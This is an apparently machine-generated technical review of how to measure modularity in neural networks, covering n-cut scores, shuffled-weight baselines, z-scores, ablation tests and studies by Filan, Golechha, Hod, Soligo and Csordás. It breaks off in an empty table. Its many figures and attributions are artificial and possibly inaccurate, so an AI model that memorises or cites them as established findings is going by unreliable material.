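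Consensus clustering turns this matrix into a single partition. *Modularity maximization as a flexible and generic framework* (2021), a guide for brain researchers, describes doing this by treating the matrix as a new graph and maximizing modularity again. With Q's usual null model, this can reintroduce the resolution limit. In the example, the weight between neighbouring cliques is 25 × 0.5 = 12.5. Each clique has a volume of 2 × 10 + 2 × 12.5 = 45, so T is 1,350 and the expected weight is 45²/1,350 = 1.5. Since the actual weight exceeds the expected weight, the search would merge neighbouring cliques again. An analyst should therefore check which neurons almost always stay together in the matrix before accepting a consensus partition.

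High agreement alone is not evidence of modules. If every run divides an MLP between the same two layers, the ARI will be 1 even if the columns are indistinguishable. These measures also apply only to partitions of the same network. Two networks trained from different random starting weights can learn similar solutions with their neurons in a different order, so the analyst would first have to match their neurons, for example by how they respond to the same inputs.

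## Comparing the score with shuffled and untrained networks

A search for groups finds fairly good ones even in random weights, so a partition score alone doesn't show whether training produced the groups. The n-cuts Filan and colleagues published for MLPs divided into twelve groups show how much of a score can come from causes other than training.

| Graph | n-cut |
|---|---|
| Expected by chance for a fixed partition | 11 |
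| Untrained MLPs | 10.2 to 10.4 |
| Shuffled copies of pruned MLPs trained on MNIST | 9.183 |
| Pruned MLPs trained on MNIST | 8.880 |

The trained networks score 2.12 below the chance value. Searching for good groups in random weights accounts for about 0.7 of this difference. About 1.1 more comes from the sizes of the weights, including the many zeros that pruning leaves. Only 0.30, or 14 per cent, depends on which neurons the weights connect.

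### What each baseline holds fixed

Baselines differ in what they share with the trained network, and therefore in what a better score can mean.

| Baseline | Same as in the trained network | What a better score can reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | Architecture | Sizes of the weights, their arrangement, or both |
| Weights shuffled within each layer | Architecture and the exact set of weights in each layer | Arrangement of the weights |
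| Remaining weights shuffled among the remaining connections | All of the above, and which connections survived pruning | Arrangement of the weights on those connections |
| Rewired connections | Architecture and each neuron's number of connections | Which neurons connect to which, beyond how many connections each has |
| Fully connected network, trained the same way | Architecture and task | Pruning |

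An untrained network is a weak baseline for a pruned one. Filan and colleagues trained MLPs on randomly labeled images of random pixels, and the networks classified no better than chance. After pruning, their average n-cut was 9.336, well below the untrained range. Shuffled copies of the pruned networks averaged 9.326, so the low score came from sparsity rather than anything the networks had learned.

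Shuffling within each layer removes this problem because the copies are as sparse as the original. It also preserves the layered structure, so a trained network can't score better than its copies just by splitting between layers. But the test can then miss columns that exist, as it may have done with two groups.

Shuffling also evens out the neurons' degrees, meaning the total weight of each neuron's connections. Some neurons in a trained network may have mostly heavy weights and others mostly light ones, while in a shuffled copy each neuron gets a random mixture. A difference in score could therefore come from uneven degrees instead of groups. In a pruned network, an analyst can partly control for this by picking two connections between the same two layers, from a to b and from c to d, and replacing them with connections from a to d and from c to b, unless either already exists. Repeating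 this many times scrambles the connections without changing how many each neuron has. The total weight at each neuron can still change, so this baseline does not fully preserve the degrees.

To test whether the choice of surviving connections explains the result, Filan and colleagues shuffled only the non-zero weights. The trained networks they examined still had lower n-cuts than these shuffled copies. The copies had lower n-cuts than fully shuffled ones, especially for networks trained with dropout. Both the surviving connections and their weights therefore contribute to the score.

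Comparing pruned networks with fully connected ones can exaggerate the effect of pruning on modularity. Pruning lowered the average n-cut on MNIST by 1.14, from 10.024 to 8.880. But the average for shuffled copies also fell by 0.98, from 10.165 to 9.183, so we would expect most of the drop in any equally sparse network.

### Calculating a p-value and a z-score

To test a network against shuffled copies, an analyst runs the same search on the network and on every copy. The settings must match, since extra search attempts on the trained network alone would favour it. If r of the n copies have an n-cut as low as the trained network's or lower, the one-sided p-value is

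p = (r + 1) / (n + 1).

Adding 1 to both counts treats the trained network as one of the possible arrangements, so p is never zero. Filan and colleagues used 50 shuffled copies in most experiments. A network that scores as more modular than all 50 has p = 1/51 = 0.0196, just under the threshold of 0.02 in their tables. With 320 copies, the lowest possible p is 1/321, or about 0.003.

The p-value stops falling once a network beats every copy, however large its lead. A z-score measures the lead in standard deviations:

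z = (n-cut − average n-cut of the copies) / standard deviation of the copies.

A negative z means the trained network is more clusterable than its average copy. For the pruned MLPs on MNIST, the copies have a standard deviation of 0.031, so z is about (8.880 − 9.183)/0.031 = −9.8. This figure is rough because it uses averages over five networks.

Training several networks makes the test much stronger. If training had no effect on the arrangement, the chance that one network would beat all 50 copies is 1 in 51, and the chance that five independent networks would all do so is 1 in 51⁵, or about 1 in 345 million. False positives become more likely, however, when many kinds of network are tested. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* reports 60 such tests with 320 copies each, without correcting for the number of tests. This hardly matters, because about 0.2 positive results would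 be expected by chance and the study found 47.

A shuffled baseline can also be built into the score. *Synaptic clustering emerges from learning and supports covariance discrimination* (2026) does this for model neurons whose branches each receive some of 200 inputs. The inputs form 20 blocks, and the score uses entropy to measure how widely a branch's weights spread over them. A branch with five inputs can reach at most five blocks, so its entropy is at most log₂ 5 = 2.3 bits, compared with 4.3 bits for an even spread over all 20. Branches with few inputs would therefore look clustered even if their inputs were random. To correct for this, the study places each branch's weights on random inputs 2,000 times and normalizes the observed entropy by the entropy expected from these random placements.

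### Results for multilayer perceptrons

Filan and colleagues trained five MLPs in each condition, first for 20 passes through the data and then for another 20 while pruning 90 per cent of the weights. The table gives their averages for MNIST and the z-scores calculated from those averages.

| Training | Pruned | n-cut | n-cut of copies | Approximate z | Networks below all 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
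| No regularization | No | 10.024 | 10.165 | −4 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | No | 9.97 | 10.30 | −3 | 5 of 5 |
| L1 | No | 9.06 | 6.50 | +18 | 0 of 5 |
| L2 | No | 9.639 | 9.387 | +4 | 1 of 5 |
| No regularization | Yes | 8.880 | 9.183 | −10 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | Yes | 8.350 | 9.247 | −23 | 5 of 5 |
| L1 | Yes | 10.063 | 2.72 | +22 | 0 of 5 |
| L2 | Yes | 8.335 | 8.599 | −3 | 3 of 5 |

The pattern was the same on Fashion-MNIST. Across both datasets, each of the 40 networks trained without L1 or L2 penalties had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffled copies. Filan and colleagues conclude that image-classifying MLPs trained with neither penalty are reliably more clusterable than 98 per cent of their shuffled copies.

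Trained image classifiers do not reliably score as more modular than their shuffled copies. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* reports results for MLPs trained on greyscale versions of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The researchers divided each network's neurons into four groups. Without dropout, only one of ten networks scored as more modular than all of its shuffled copies, and five scored as less modular than every copy. With dropout, nine of ten scored as more modular than all of their copies. The networks classified only about 42 per cent of new images correctly, so they may not have learned enough to develop the same structure as networks trained on other tasks.

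Experiments with random data help explain where the clusterability comes from. The networks could not memorize 60,000 random images, and none of the 20 pruned networks had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffled copies. Training for 1,000 passes instead of 20 made no difference. Filan and colleagues then reduced the set to 3,000 images, and the networks trained without dropout memorized all the labels. All ten of these networks had a lower n-cut than every one of their shuffled copies, averaging 8.746 against 9.154 for the copies.

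Filan and colleagues reasonably infer that clusterability is a by-product of learning or memorization, and that the training algorithm doesn't produce it automatically. Networks that memorized random images with random labels, which have no natural sub-tasks, were about as clusterable as networks that had learned to recognize digits. So if a network is more clusterable than its shuffled copies, that is not evidence that it has divided its task into meaningful parts.

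A test with mixed datasets supports the same conclusion. If separate regions of a network handled different kinds of images, a network trained on two kinds should have a lower n-cut than networks trained on either kind alone. Filan and colleagues mixed MNIST with images of vertical lines, which the network had to count. Without dropout, the average n-cut was 8.880 for digits, 7.361 for lines, 7.955 for the mixture, and 8.26 for a mixture in which digits and lines never shared a label. Both mixtures had averages between those of the two original datasets, contrary to the prediction, but the result may not generalize because line counting is such an artificial task.

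Another task, calculating 512 polynomials from two input numbers, did seem to favour shared parts. The polynomials were all built from the same eight non-constant terms, which the network could calculate somewhat separately and combine at the end. All five unregularized networks had lower scores, meaning they were more clusterable, than all of their shuffled copies, both before and after pruning. The average gap after pruning was 1.29, about four times that on MNIST. For networks trained with L1 or L2 regularization, 18 of the 20 scores were also below those of all their copies, so these penalties do not always prevent relative clusterability.

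### Results for convolutional networks

Results for convolutional networks (CNNs) are much more mixed. Filan and colleagues trained small CNNs on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They also trained VGGs, which are deeper networks with a plain stack of convolutional layers, on CIFAR-10.

| Network and training | Pruned | n-cut | n-cut of copies | Networks below all 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN on MNIST | No | 10.687 | 10.673 | 0 of 5 |
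| Small CNN on MNIST | Yes | 10.462 | 10.034 | 0 of 5 |
| Small CNN on MNIST, L2 | No | 8.050 | 10.252 | 5 of 5 |
| Small CNN on MNIST, L2 | Yes | 10.754 | 9.764 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG | No | 8.189 | 3.819 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, dropout | No | 8.844 | 8.283 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, dropout | Yes | 6.341 | 7.977 | 5 of 5 |

Without L1 or L2 regularization, only three of the 20 small CNNs had a lower n-cut than all of their shuffled copies before pruning, and none did after. Pruning lowered the CNNs' n-cuts slightly but lowered the copies' n-cuts more. With L2, all ten small CNNs passed this comparison before pruning and none did after, the opposite of the pattern for MLPs on MNIST. VGGs passed consistently only with both dropout and pruning. Filan and colleagues note that dropout is standard for these networks but pruning is not, so the VGGs that passed are not typical.

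They also scored six unpruned networks trained on ImageNet, with only one of each kind. All six had a p-value of 0.01 or 0.02.

| Network | n-cut | n-cut of copies | Reduction | Approximate z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 7.800 | 8.213 | 5.0% | −22 |
| VGG-19 | 7.330 | 7.655 | 4.2% | −8 |
| ResNet-18 | 7.90 | 8.51 | 7.2% | −2 |
| ResNet-34 | 6.318 | 6.375 | 0.9% | −57 |
| ResNet-50 | 4.125 | 4.185 | 1.4% | −60 |
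| Inception-V3 | 2.906 | 2.938 | 1.1% | −5 |

A z-score measures how confidently we can rule out chance, so a network with a more extreme z-score isn't necessarily more modular. ResNet-50 has the most extreme z-score but one of the smallest reductions in n-cut. The standard deviation of n-cut across its copies is only about 0.001, so even a tiny difference is many standard deviations. ResNet-18 has the largest reduction but the weakest z-score, because its copies vary much more.

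The arrangement of ResNet-50's weights contributes almost nothing to its low n-cut. The network's n-cut is 6.875 below the chance value of 11, and that of its shuffled copies is 6.815 below, so 99 per cent of the improvement over chance remains after shuffling. For VGG-16, 87 per cent of the improvement remains.

### When absolute and relative clusterability disagree

Absolute and relative clusterability conflict most clearly under the L1 penalty. Before pruning, the MLPs trained on MNIST with L1 had a lower n-cut than those trained without a penalty, 9.06 against 10.024, so they were more clusterable in absolute terms. But their shuffled copies averaged 6.50, so the trained networks were much less clusterable in relative terms.

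Very sparse networks can produce this conflict because shuffling breaks them into pieces. Suppose a network has three layers of four neurons, and only two connections of weight 1 remain between each pair of adjacent layers. In the trained network, all four connections meet at one middle neuron. The best split into two groups separates one outer neuron from the rest, with an n-cut of 1/1 + 1/7 = 1.14.

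Shuffling puts each pair of connections in two of 16 possible places, which gives 120 × 120 = 14,400 equally likely arrangements. In 12,624 of them, or 88 per cent, the connections form at least two separate pieces, and splitting the graph between pieces gives an n-cut of 0. Almost every copy therefore beats the trained network, although a typical copy consists of disconnected pieces that could not compute anything useful. L1 drives most weights close to zero, so something similar may have happened in the MLPs. If so, the positive z-scores mean that the trained networks were more connected than random ones, not that they lacked modules.

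The conflict is milder on the "halves" datasets, in which each input contains two small images side by side. In one version the two images belong to the same class, and in the other their classes can differ. Processing the images separately is more useful when the network has to recognize both. The table shows the results after pruning.

| Dataset | Classes | n-cut | n-cut of copies | Gap | Networks below all 50 copies |
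|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Same | 8.923 | 9.036 | 0.113 | 3 of 5 |
| MNIST | Different | 8.460 | 9.181 | 0.721 | 5 of 5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Same | 8.447 | 8.800 | 0.353 | 4 of 5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Different | 8.637 | 9.046 | 0.409 | 5 of 5 |

On MNIST, different classes led to more clusterable networks, both in absolute terms and relative to their shuffled copies. On Fashion-MNIST, they made the networks less clusterable in absolute terms but slightly more so relative to the shuffled copies. The two measures disagree in the same way for the unpruned networks.

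Small CNNs had a lower n-cut with different classes in all four comparisons, but only four of the 20 scores were below those of all copies. The versions also differ in difficulty. On Fashion-MNIST, the pruned MLPs classified 94.7 per cent of test images correctly when the classes matched and 72.4 per cent when they differed. These experiments are therefore only weak evidence that tasks with separable parts produce clusterable networks.

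The two measures also give conflicting results for Filan and colleagues' eigenvalue penalty. The table shows averages for ten small MLPs per condition, trained on digits shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels.

| Eigenvalue penalty | Pruned | n-cut | n-cut of copies | Approximate z | Networks below all 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10.020 | 10.035 | −0.5 | 2 of 10 |
| Yes | No | 8.93 | 8.14 | +3.4 | 1 of 10 |
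| No | Yes | 7.11 | 7.43 | −2.7 | 4 of 10 |
| Yes | Yes | 5.51 | 6.31 | −4.0 | 7 of 10 |

Without pruning, the penalty lowered the network's n-cut by 1.09 but lowered that of the shuffled copies by 1.90. It seems to have changed the sizes of the weights so that almost any arrangement of them is easier to divide. Filan and colleagues conclude that regularization can induce clusterability in MLPs with little loss of performance. The table supports this for absolute clusterability without pruning. But relative clusterability improved only in the pruned networks, whose accuracy fell noticeably.

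Only two of the ten unpenalized networks were more clusterable than all of their shuffled copies before pruning, and four were afterwards, whereas all the larger MLPs trained on full-sized digits were. Relative clusterability may therefore depend on the size of the network or the input, even when the task is similar.

Starting from weights that already favoured certain groups worked better. All 20 scores for MLPs trained this way were below those of all their shuffled copies, and on MNIST the average n-cut after pruning was 5.750 against 9.200, with no loss of accuracy. But the shuffle test can't distinguish groups that training created from groups that were there at the start, so an analyst would also need to score the network before training. The method had less effect on CNNs, whose pruned versions never scored below all of their copies.

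### Whether the differences are large enough to matter

The differences in n-cut are small, which is an obvious objection to these results. The maximum n-cut for twelve groups is 12, and the pruned MLPs on MNIST score 8.880 against 9.183 for their copies. On average, 74.0 per cent of a group's weight leads outside the group in the trained networks, compared with 76.5 per cent in the copies. With dropout, the figures are 69.6 and 77.1 per cent.

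A small difference can support the claim that training arranges weights in a non-random way if it is consistent, as it was in the main MLP experiments. The scale of n-cut also makes differences look smaller than they are. If each group had an equal share of every layer, the average connection inside a group would be 11 × 0.260/0.740 = 3.9 times as heavy as one between groups in the trained networks, and 3.4 times as heavy in the shuffled copies. With dropout, the ratios would be 4.8 and 3.3.

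But the reply does not support the stronger claim that these networks consist of nearly independent parts, since most of a typical group's weight leads outside it. The networks that started with grouped weights reached the same accuracy with much more separation. After pruning, their n-cut was 3.45 below that of their copies, compared with a gap of 0.30 for ordinary training. The objection therefore does little to weaken the statistical result, but it gives good reason to doubt that the groups can be studied one at a time.

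### Are pre-trained networks "highly enmeshed"?

Two later papers seem to reach the opposite conclusion. In *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability*, Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024) adapted the spectral clustering of Filan and colleagues and found that ordinary networks divide poorly into clusters. In *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) extended the work to language models and again described the clusters as "highly enmeshed".

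Their algorithm clusters one weight matrix at a time, with the input neurons of a layer as rows and its output neurons as columns. It works as follows:

1. Divide each entry by the square roots of its row sum and its column sum, so that neurons with heavy weights do not dominate.
2. Calculate the leading singular vectors of the resulting matrix, which play the same role as eigenvectors but come in pairs, one for the rows and one for the columns.
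3. Use k-means to sort the input neurons into k groups according to their entries in the row vectors, and the output neurons according to their entries in the column vectors.

An alternative version replaces the weights with a measure of how similarly they change during training. To score the groups, Golechha and colleagues define clusterability in the 2025 paper as the share of squared weight that stays inside them:

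C = (sum of w_ij² for i and j in the same group) / (sum of all w_ij²).

The 2024 formula uses plain weights, and the paper calls the result "enmeshment" although a higher value means less enmeshment. Squaring stops positive and negative weights from cancelling and usually changes the score. In the running example with e = 0.2, C for the columns is 0.83 with plain weights and 0.96 with squared weights. Both papers nevertheless report 0.6 for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and divided into two groups.

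Golechha and colleagues compare this 0.6 with 1/k = 0.5, the value for random groups. They do not compare it with the best groups in a layer of random weights, which would be a stricter test. A rough estimate is possible from random matrix theory. For n input and n output neurons with random weights, splitting both sides by the signs of the leading informative singular vectors gives

C ≈ 1/2 + (2/π) × (σ/μ) / √n,

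where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the edge weights. The clustered layer seems to have 64 neurons on each side. If its weights followed a normal distribution, σ/μ would be 0.76 for absolute weights and 1.41 for squared ones, and C would be about 0.56 or 0.61. The published score may therefore be no better than that of random weights.

The input and output groups may also be mismatched. The published algorithm sorts input and output neurons separately and includes no step for matching the two sets of groups. If the labels did not match, even a perfectly modular layer would score 1/k on average, where k is the number of groups. Before any training for modularity, Pythia-70m, a small language model, scored 0.240 with four groups, 0.161 with six and 0.120 with eight. These scores are all slightly below 1/k, which gives some reason for concern because a successful search should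 do better than chance. However, they might instead refer to the arbitrary blocks of neurons that Golechha and colleagues used for training, in which case they are little evidence of whether better groups exist.

Whatever the cause, the verdicts conflict less than they seem to. The fairest way to compare the scores is to put them on a common scale, where 0 per cent is the chance value and 100 per cent is complete separation. For groups of equal volume, a score's position on this scale is 1 − n-cut/(k − 1), or (C − 1/k)/(1 − 1/k).

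| Network | Groups | Published score | Position on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained MLP | 12 | n-cut 10.2 to 10.4 | 5 to 7% |
| MLP on MNIST, not pruned | 12 | n-cut 10.024 | 9% |
| MLP on MNIST, pruned | 12 | n-cut 8.880 | 19% |
| MLP on MNIST, pruned, with dropout | 12 | n-cut 8.350 | 24% |
| CNN on CIFAR-10, one layer | 2 | C = 0.60 | 20% |
| Pythia-70m, trained for modularity | 2 | C = 0.983 | 97% |

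The scale is only approximate, since the studies divide different parts of their networks into different numbers of groups. Still, the network that Golechha and colleagues call enmeshed is about as well separated as the pruned MLPs of Filan and colleagues. Filan and colleagues ask whether the weights are more clustered than expected by chance, while Golechha and colleagues ask whether the groups are separate enough to study in isolation. A network can easily meet the first standard without meeting the second.

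For the same reason, the two later papers neither replicate nor refute the earlier result, since neither compares a network with shuffled copies of itself. Lange and colleagues provide some independent support for the effect of dropout, but they scored graphs that link similar neurons and compared the scores with those of untrained networks.

Golechha and colleagues responded to the low scores by fixing the groups in advance and adding a reward for clusterability to the usual training objective. Pythia-70m reached a C of 0.983 with two groups and 0.946 with eight after two passes through the training data. A small transformer learned modular addition (addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock) with every component almost completely separated. These scores show that high absolute clusterability is achievable, but not that the groups have distinct functions, because training rewarded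 the score itself.

The evidence on function also changed between versions. In the early 2025 version, Golechha and colleagues reported that the groups specialized in different classes of image, and that the circuits for each class had on average 61 per cent more parameters in an ordinary CIFAR-10 network than in a modular one. In a later version, retitled *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, they still find smaller circuits in the modular network but no increase in specialization. Golechha also withdrew a newer version of the 2024 paper in July 2025.

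## Checking the groups against what they do

A group of neurons can be more tightly connected than its shuffled copies without having a distinct function. To find out whether it has one, an analyst has to run the network and either interfere with the group or record what its neurons respond to.

### Removing a group

The most direct test is removal, also called a lesion or ablation. The analyst sets all the weights into and out of the group to zero and measures how far accuracy falls on new data. A large drop shows that the network relies on the group, but not what the group does. She can learn more by measuring the drop separately for each class of image or each known sub-task. Removing a group that recognizes only vehicles should make the network worse at recognizing cars and trucks but not cats.

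The fall in accuracy means little by itself, because removing any ten neurons lowers accuracy somewhat, and probably more in a narrow layer than in a wide one. The usual control is therefore to remove a random group of the same size from the same layer.

Duplicate neurons can make even this comparison misleading. Suppose a layer consists of four copies of one neuron and four of another, and the next layer needs only one copy of each. Removing four neurons then does harm only if they are all copies of the same neuron, which is true of just 2 of the 70 possible groups of four. Each set of copies therefore looks far more important than a random group, although its four neurons all do the same job. Lange and colleagues suspected that dropout produces near-copies of this kind.

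Removal also puts the network in a state that did not occur in training. If a neuron's activation is usually close to 5, a value of zero may disrupt later layers simply because it is unusual. Wang (2026) reduced this problem by holding attention heads at their average output instead of switching them off.

### Importance and coherence

Hod and colleagues used the fall in accuracy as their measure of importance, and they measured coherence in three ways:

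- Class range: the fall in accuracy for the worst-affected class minus the fall for the least-affected class.
- Visualization score: a program adjusts the pixels of an image to make the group's activations as large as possible, and the score is the total size they reach. If one image strongly excites the whole group, its neurons probably respond to related features.
- Output entropy: the network's uncertainty about the class of that image. Low entropy suggests that the group is associated with a particular class.

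They divided each network in four ways, using either a weight graph or a correlation graph, and clustering either the whole network at once or each layer separately by its connections to the neighbouring layers. They then split every group that spanned several layers into one piece per layer and compared each piece with 19 random sets of neurons. As a result, they never removed a whole module that ran from input to output. If the remaining pieces of a module can partly compensate for the one removed, this test will underestimate the module's importance.

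In another test, on a task with known parts, MLPs saw two digits side by side and had to give the last digit of their sum. Almost all the groups in the first layer responded mainly to one half of the picture, and they were more selective than random groups.

### Two statistics for the same groups

Hod and colleagues rank each piece among its 19 random sets and convert the rank to a percentile p, from 0.025 for the best of the 20 to 0.975 for the worst. The Fisher statistic for a network with n pieces is

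F = −(1/n) Σ ln p_i.

Its expected value is 0.98 if the pieces are no better than random sets. The effect measure compares the sizes of the measurements instead of their ranks. It is the average over pieces of

2x / (x + μ),

where x is the damage from removing the piece and μ is the average damage from removing its random sets. A value above 1 suggests that the typical piece is more important than a random set.

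The two statistics can support opposite conclusions. For VGGs trained on CIFAR-10 and divided network-wide using a weight graph, the Fisher statistic for the fall in accuracy was 1.50, far above chance, but the effect measure was only 0.682.

A simple example produces the same pattern. Suppose half of the pieces do twice as much damage as an average random set and beat all 19 sets, while the other half do no damage and lose to all 19. Then

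F = (−ln 0.025 − ln 0.975)/2 = (3.69 + 0.03)/2 = 1.86,

effect measure = (2 × 2/(2 + 1) + 0)/2 = 0.67.

On average, these pieces do exactly as much damage as random sets. The effect measure is still below 1 because a piece's value rises by only 0.33 if it does twice the usual damage but falls by 1 if it does none. The Fisher statistic is biased the other way because very good ranks raise it much more than very bad ranks lower it.

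Hod and colleagues count a high Fisher statistic as a positive result, even when the effect measure is low, because it shows that the partition contains some unusually important groups. This is reasonable for finding candidates for closer study, but it doesn't justify the claim that a typical group in the partition has its own function.

### Whether the choice of graph mattered

The table gives the Fisher statistic for each network and construction, with the effect measure in brackets. The results for MNIST and CIFAR-10 are averages over five networks.

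| Test and network | Weights, network-wide | Weights, by layer | Correlations, network-wide | Correlations, by layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: MLP, MNIST | 2.13 (1.12) | 2.05 (1.06) | 1.46 (0.88) | 1.69 (0.93) |
| Accuracy: CNN, MNIST | 1.29 (0.84) | 1.10 (0.81) | 1.73 (1.08) | 1.46 (0.94) |
| Accuracy: VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 (0.68) | 1.15 (0.81) | 1.40 (0.93) | 1.56 (0.96) |
| Accuracy: VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 (1.21) | 2.15 (1.17) | 1.89 (1.13) | 1.66 (1.06) |
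| Accuracy: ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.42 (0.93) | 1.29 (0.97) | 1.30 (0.98) | 1.31 (0.98) |
| Visualization: MLP, MNIST | 1.32 (1.00) | 1.21 (1.02) | 1.34 (1.02) | 1.36 (1.03) |
| Visualization: CNN, MNIST | 1.10 (1.00) | 1.02 (1.00) | 1.09 (0.93) | 1.05 (0.93) |
| Visualization: VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.46 (0.87) | 1.00 (1.01) | 2.34 (1.33) | 2.67 (1.38) |
| Visualization: VGG-16, ImageNet | 1.72 (1.04) | 1.90 (1.08) | 1.82 (1.07) | 1.85 (1.06) |
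| Visualization: VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.91 (1.06) | 2.23 (1.10) | 1.87 (1.05) | 2.01 (1.08) |

After correction for the number of tests, 19 of the 20 Fisher statistics for accuracy were significantly above chance, as were 15 of the 20 for visualization. But only five of the 20 effect measures for accuracy were more than two standard errors above 1, and four of those five were for VGG-16.

The groups rarely specialized in particular classes. The Fisher statistic was significant in only two of 20 cases for class range and four of 20 for output entropy. In VGG-16, removing a group tended to harm the classes more evenly than removing a random set. Hod and colleagues conclude that the groups perform coherent sub-tasks that are not specific to a class. Detecting a texture that appears in many kinds of object would be an example.

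They found no clear difference between the four constructions. This surprised them because a weight graph contains no information about how the network behaves on data. The averages mostly support the finding. For accuracy, the average Fisher statistic was 1.78 for network-wide weight graphs and between 1.54 and 1.56 for the other three. For visualization, it was about 1.5 for the weight graphs and 1.7 to 1.8 for the correlation graphs, but the whole gap comes from the VGGs on CIFAR-10. Without them, all four averages are between 1.51 and 1.59.

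Graph construction therefore does not always decide the outcome. But the four constructions may have found different groups despite their similar scores, and Hod and colleagues did not compare the groups' members. The visualization test may also favour correlation graphs, because a single image can easily excite neurons that respond alike, which could explain the exception on CIFAR-10.

Hod and colleagues considered whether duplicate neurons could explain their results. They argue that correlation graphs should be better for finding duplicates, yet groups from these graphs were not reliably more important or coherent. They also tested VGGs trained without dropout or L2, which should contain fewer duplicates, and report that many of the scores were higher. But their tables give identical figures for these networks for removal and visualization, so at least one set is probably a copying error.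 The argument from correlation graphs is sounder, though it shows only that duplicates are not the whole explanation.

### Interventions on a known behaviour

Soligo and colleagues could make a more specific prediction, because each group in their grid-world networks seemed to control movement along one axis. In three example networks, they disabled a group by setting all its parameters to −50 and counted the agent's moves over 10,000 episodes. The table shows the share of moves along the axis that the disabled group seemed to control. The last column is calculated from these shares.

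| Task | Axis | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles in three dimensions | Forward and backward | 36.1% | 6.3% | 82% |
| Obstacles in three dimensions | Left and right | 42.6% | 6.2% | 85% |
| Obstacles in three dimensions | Up and down | 21.3% | 6.0% | 72% |
| Two keys, strong wiring penalty | Up and down | 51.0% | 2.4% | 95% |
| Two keys, strong wiring penalty | Left and right | 49.0% | 3.0% | 94% |
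| Two keys, weak wiring penalty | Up and down | 50.1% | 4.8% | 90% |
| Two keys, weak wiring penalty | Left and right | 49.9% | 28.0% | 44% |

Soligo and colleagues give slightly different figures for some of these, including 83 per cent for the first and 42 per cent for the last. The network with the weak wiring penalty had the smallest fall, and its groups were less separate. We would expect this if separation in the wiring helps to separate functions.

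These effects are much easier to interpret than a general loss of accuracy, but the test favors the groups because each one includes the output neurons for its own moves. Large negative weights into the "left" and "right" outputs could suppress those moves whatever the group's hidden neurons do, so a group with the right outputs and the wrong hidden neurons might also pass. Soligo and colleagues report no comparison with random groups. A stricter test would leave the output weights alone, disable only the group's hidden neurons, and compare the effect with that of disabling random hidden neurons.

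Soligo and colleagues also conclude that the remaining groups keep their decision-making ability, because the share of moves that ended in failure did not rise. With the forward-backward group disabled, the share of left-right moves that ended in failure fell from 8.3 to 2.5 per cent, but the share that reached the goal also fell, from 21.7 to 1.2 per cent. An agent that can barely move along one axis often cannot reach the goal even if its other groups work well, so we cannot tell from either figure whether they still do.

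Reversing the signs of a group's parameters reduced reward more than disabling the group did. In the three-dimensional task, the average reward per episode was 0.77 for the intact network, 0.46 with one group disabled and 0.21 with one group reversed. With the forward-backward group reversed, 84 per cent of moves were along that axis, but almost none reached the goal. This suggests that the group affects which way the agent moves along the axis as well as how often it does so.

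### Starting with a function

An analyst can also start with a function and look for the weights that perform it. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, did this with learned weight masks. They froze a trained network and gave each weight a probability of staying in it, initially 0.9. They then trained these probabilities on one sub-task, with a penalty that lowered a weight's probability unless the weight was useful. After training, they kept the weights with a probability above 0.5 and set the rest to zero. The mask could only keep or remove weights, because rescaling them could create a function the network did not have.

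Csordás and colleagues look for groups of weights because they regard neurons as little more than wires. Two functions can use the same neuron but different weights. This is an objection to every partition of neurons, since a partition must put each neuron in one group.

In one experiment, a network received four numbers and had to output a + b and c + d, both modulo 100, through separate inputs and outputs. The network learned addition twice, although it could have used the same weights for both sums, especially since the feed-forward version received only one pair at a time. With only the weights from the first pair's mask, it was 100 per cent accurate on the first pair and 1 per cent accurate on the second, no better than guessing. With only the other weights, it was 20 per cent accurate on the first pair and 94 per cent accurate on the second. In a recurrent network, the other weights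 gave 2 per cent accuracy on the first pair and 100 per cent on the second.

Such a network would probably get a high structural score, and removing either half would damage only one of the sums, even though both halves perform the same operation. Csordás and colleagues also trained networks to add or multiply using the same inputs and outputs. The two operations shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers. They conclude that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the operations are. Columns in a network with separate inputs may therefore reflect the layout of the data rather than a division of the task into different skills.

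The overlap between masks is hard to interpret by itself. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, so even if it used all of addition's weights, the shared weights would be only 1/3.8 = 26 per cent of the two masks' combined weights. Csordás and colleagues therefore also divide the overlap by the size of the smaller mask, which would give 100 per cent here, and rely mainly on changes in performance.

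They also found specialization by class in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. When they trained masks on nine of the ten classes, accuracy dropped sharply on the missing class but only slightly on the others. Without the weights specific to airplanes, for example, the network tended to misclassify airplanes as birds or ships, which also appear against blue backgrounds. Hod and colleagues found little specialization by class, but the two results are compatible because weights that serve one class may be spread over many neurons that also serve others, in which case no group of whole neurons would isolate them. If the groups from a graph fail a functional test, the network may still have specialized parts of another kind.

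### How much structure specialization needs

Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, varied structural modularity directly and measured the effect on function. They built networks from two recurrent halves of 100 neurons each. Each half saw one handwritten digit, and the network had to report one of the two digits, depending on whether both were odd or both even. The halves could solve this task by exchanging a single bit of information. A fraction p of the 10,000 possible connections in each direction joined the halves, which gives

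Q = ½ (1 − p)/(1 + p).

This is the formula for the columns of the running example, with p in place of e.

They measured each half's specialization in three ways. They retrained a small readout to see how well the half could identify each digit, checked how many of the weights in each digit's mask were in that half, and measured how similar the half's activity was when one digit stayed the same and the other changed. If M_own and M_other are a half's results for its own digit and the other digit, its specialization is

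(M_own − M_other) / (M_own + M_other).

The three measures agreed that specialization increased with structural modularity, but only at very high levels of Q.

| Connections in each direction | Q | Q as a share of its maximum, 0.5 | Specialization |
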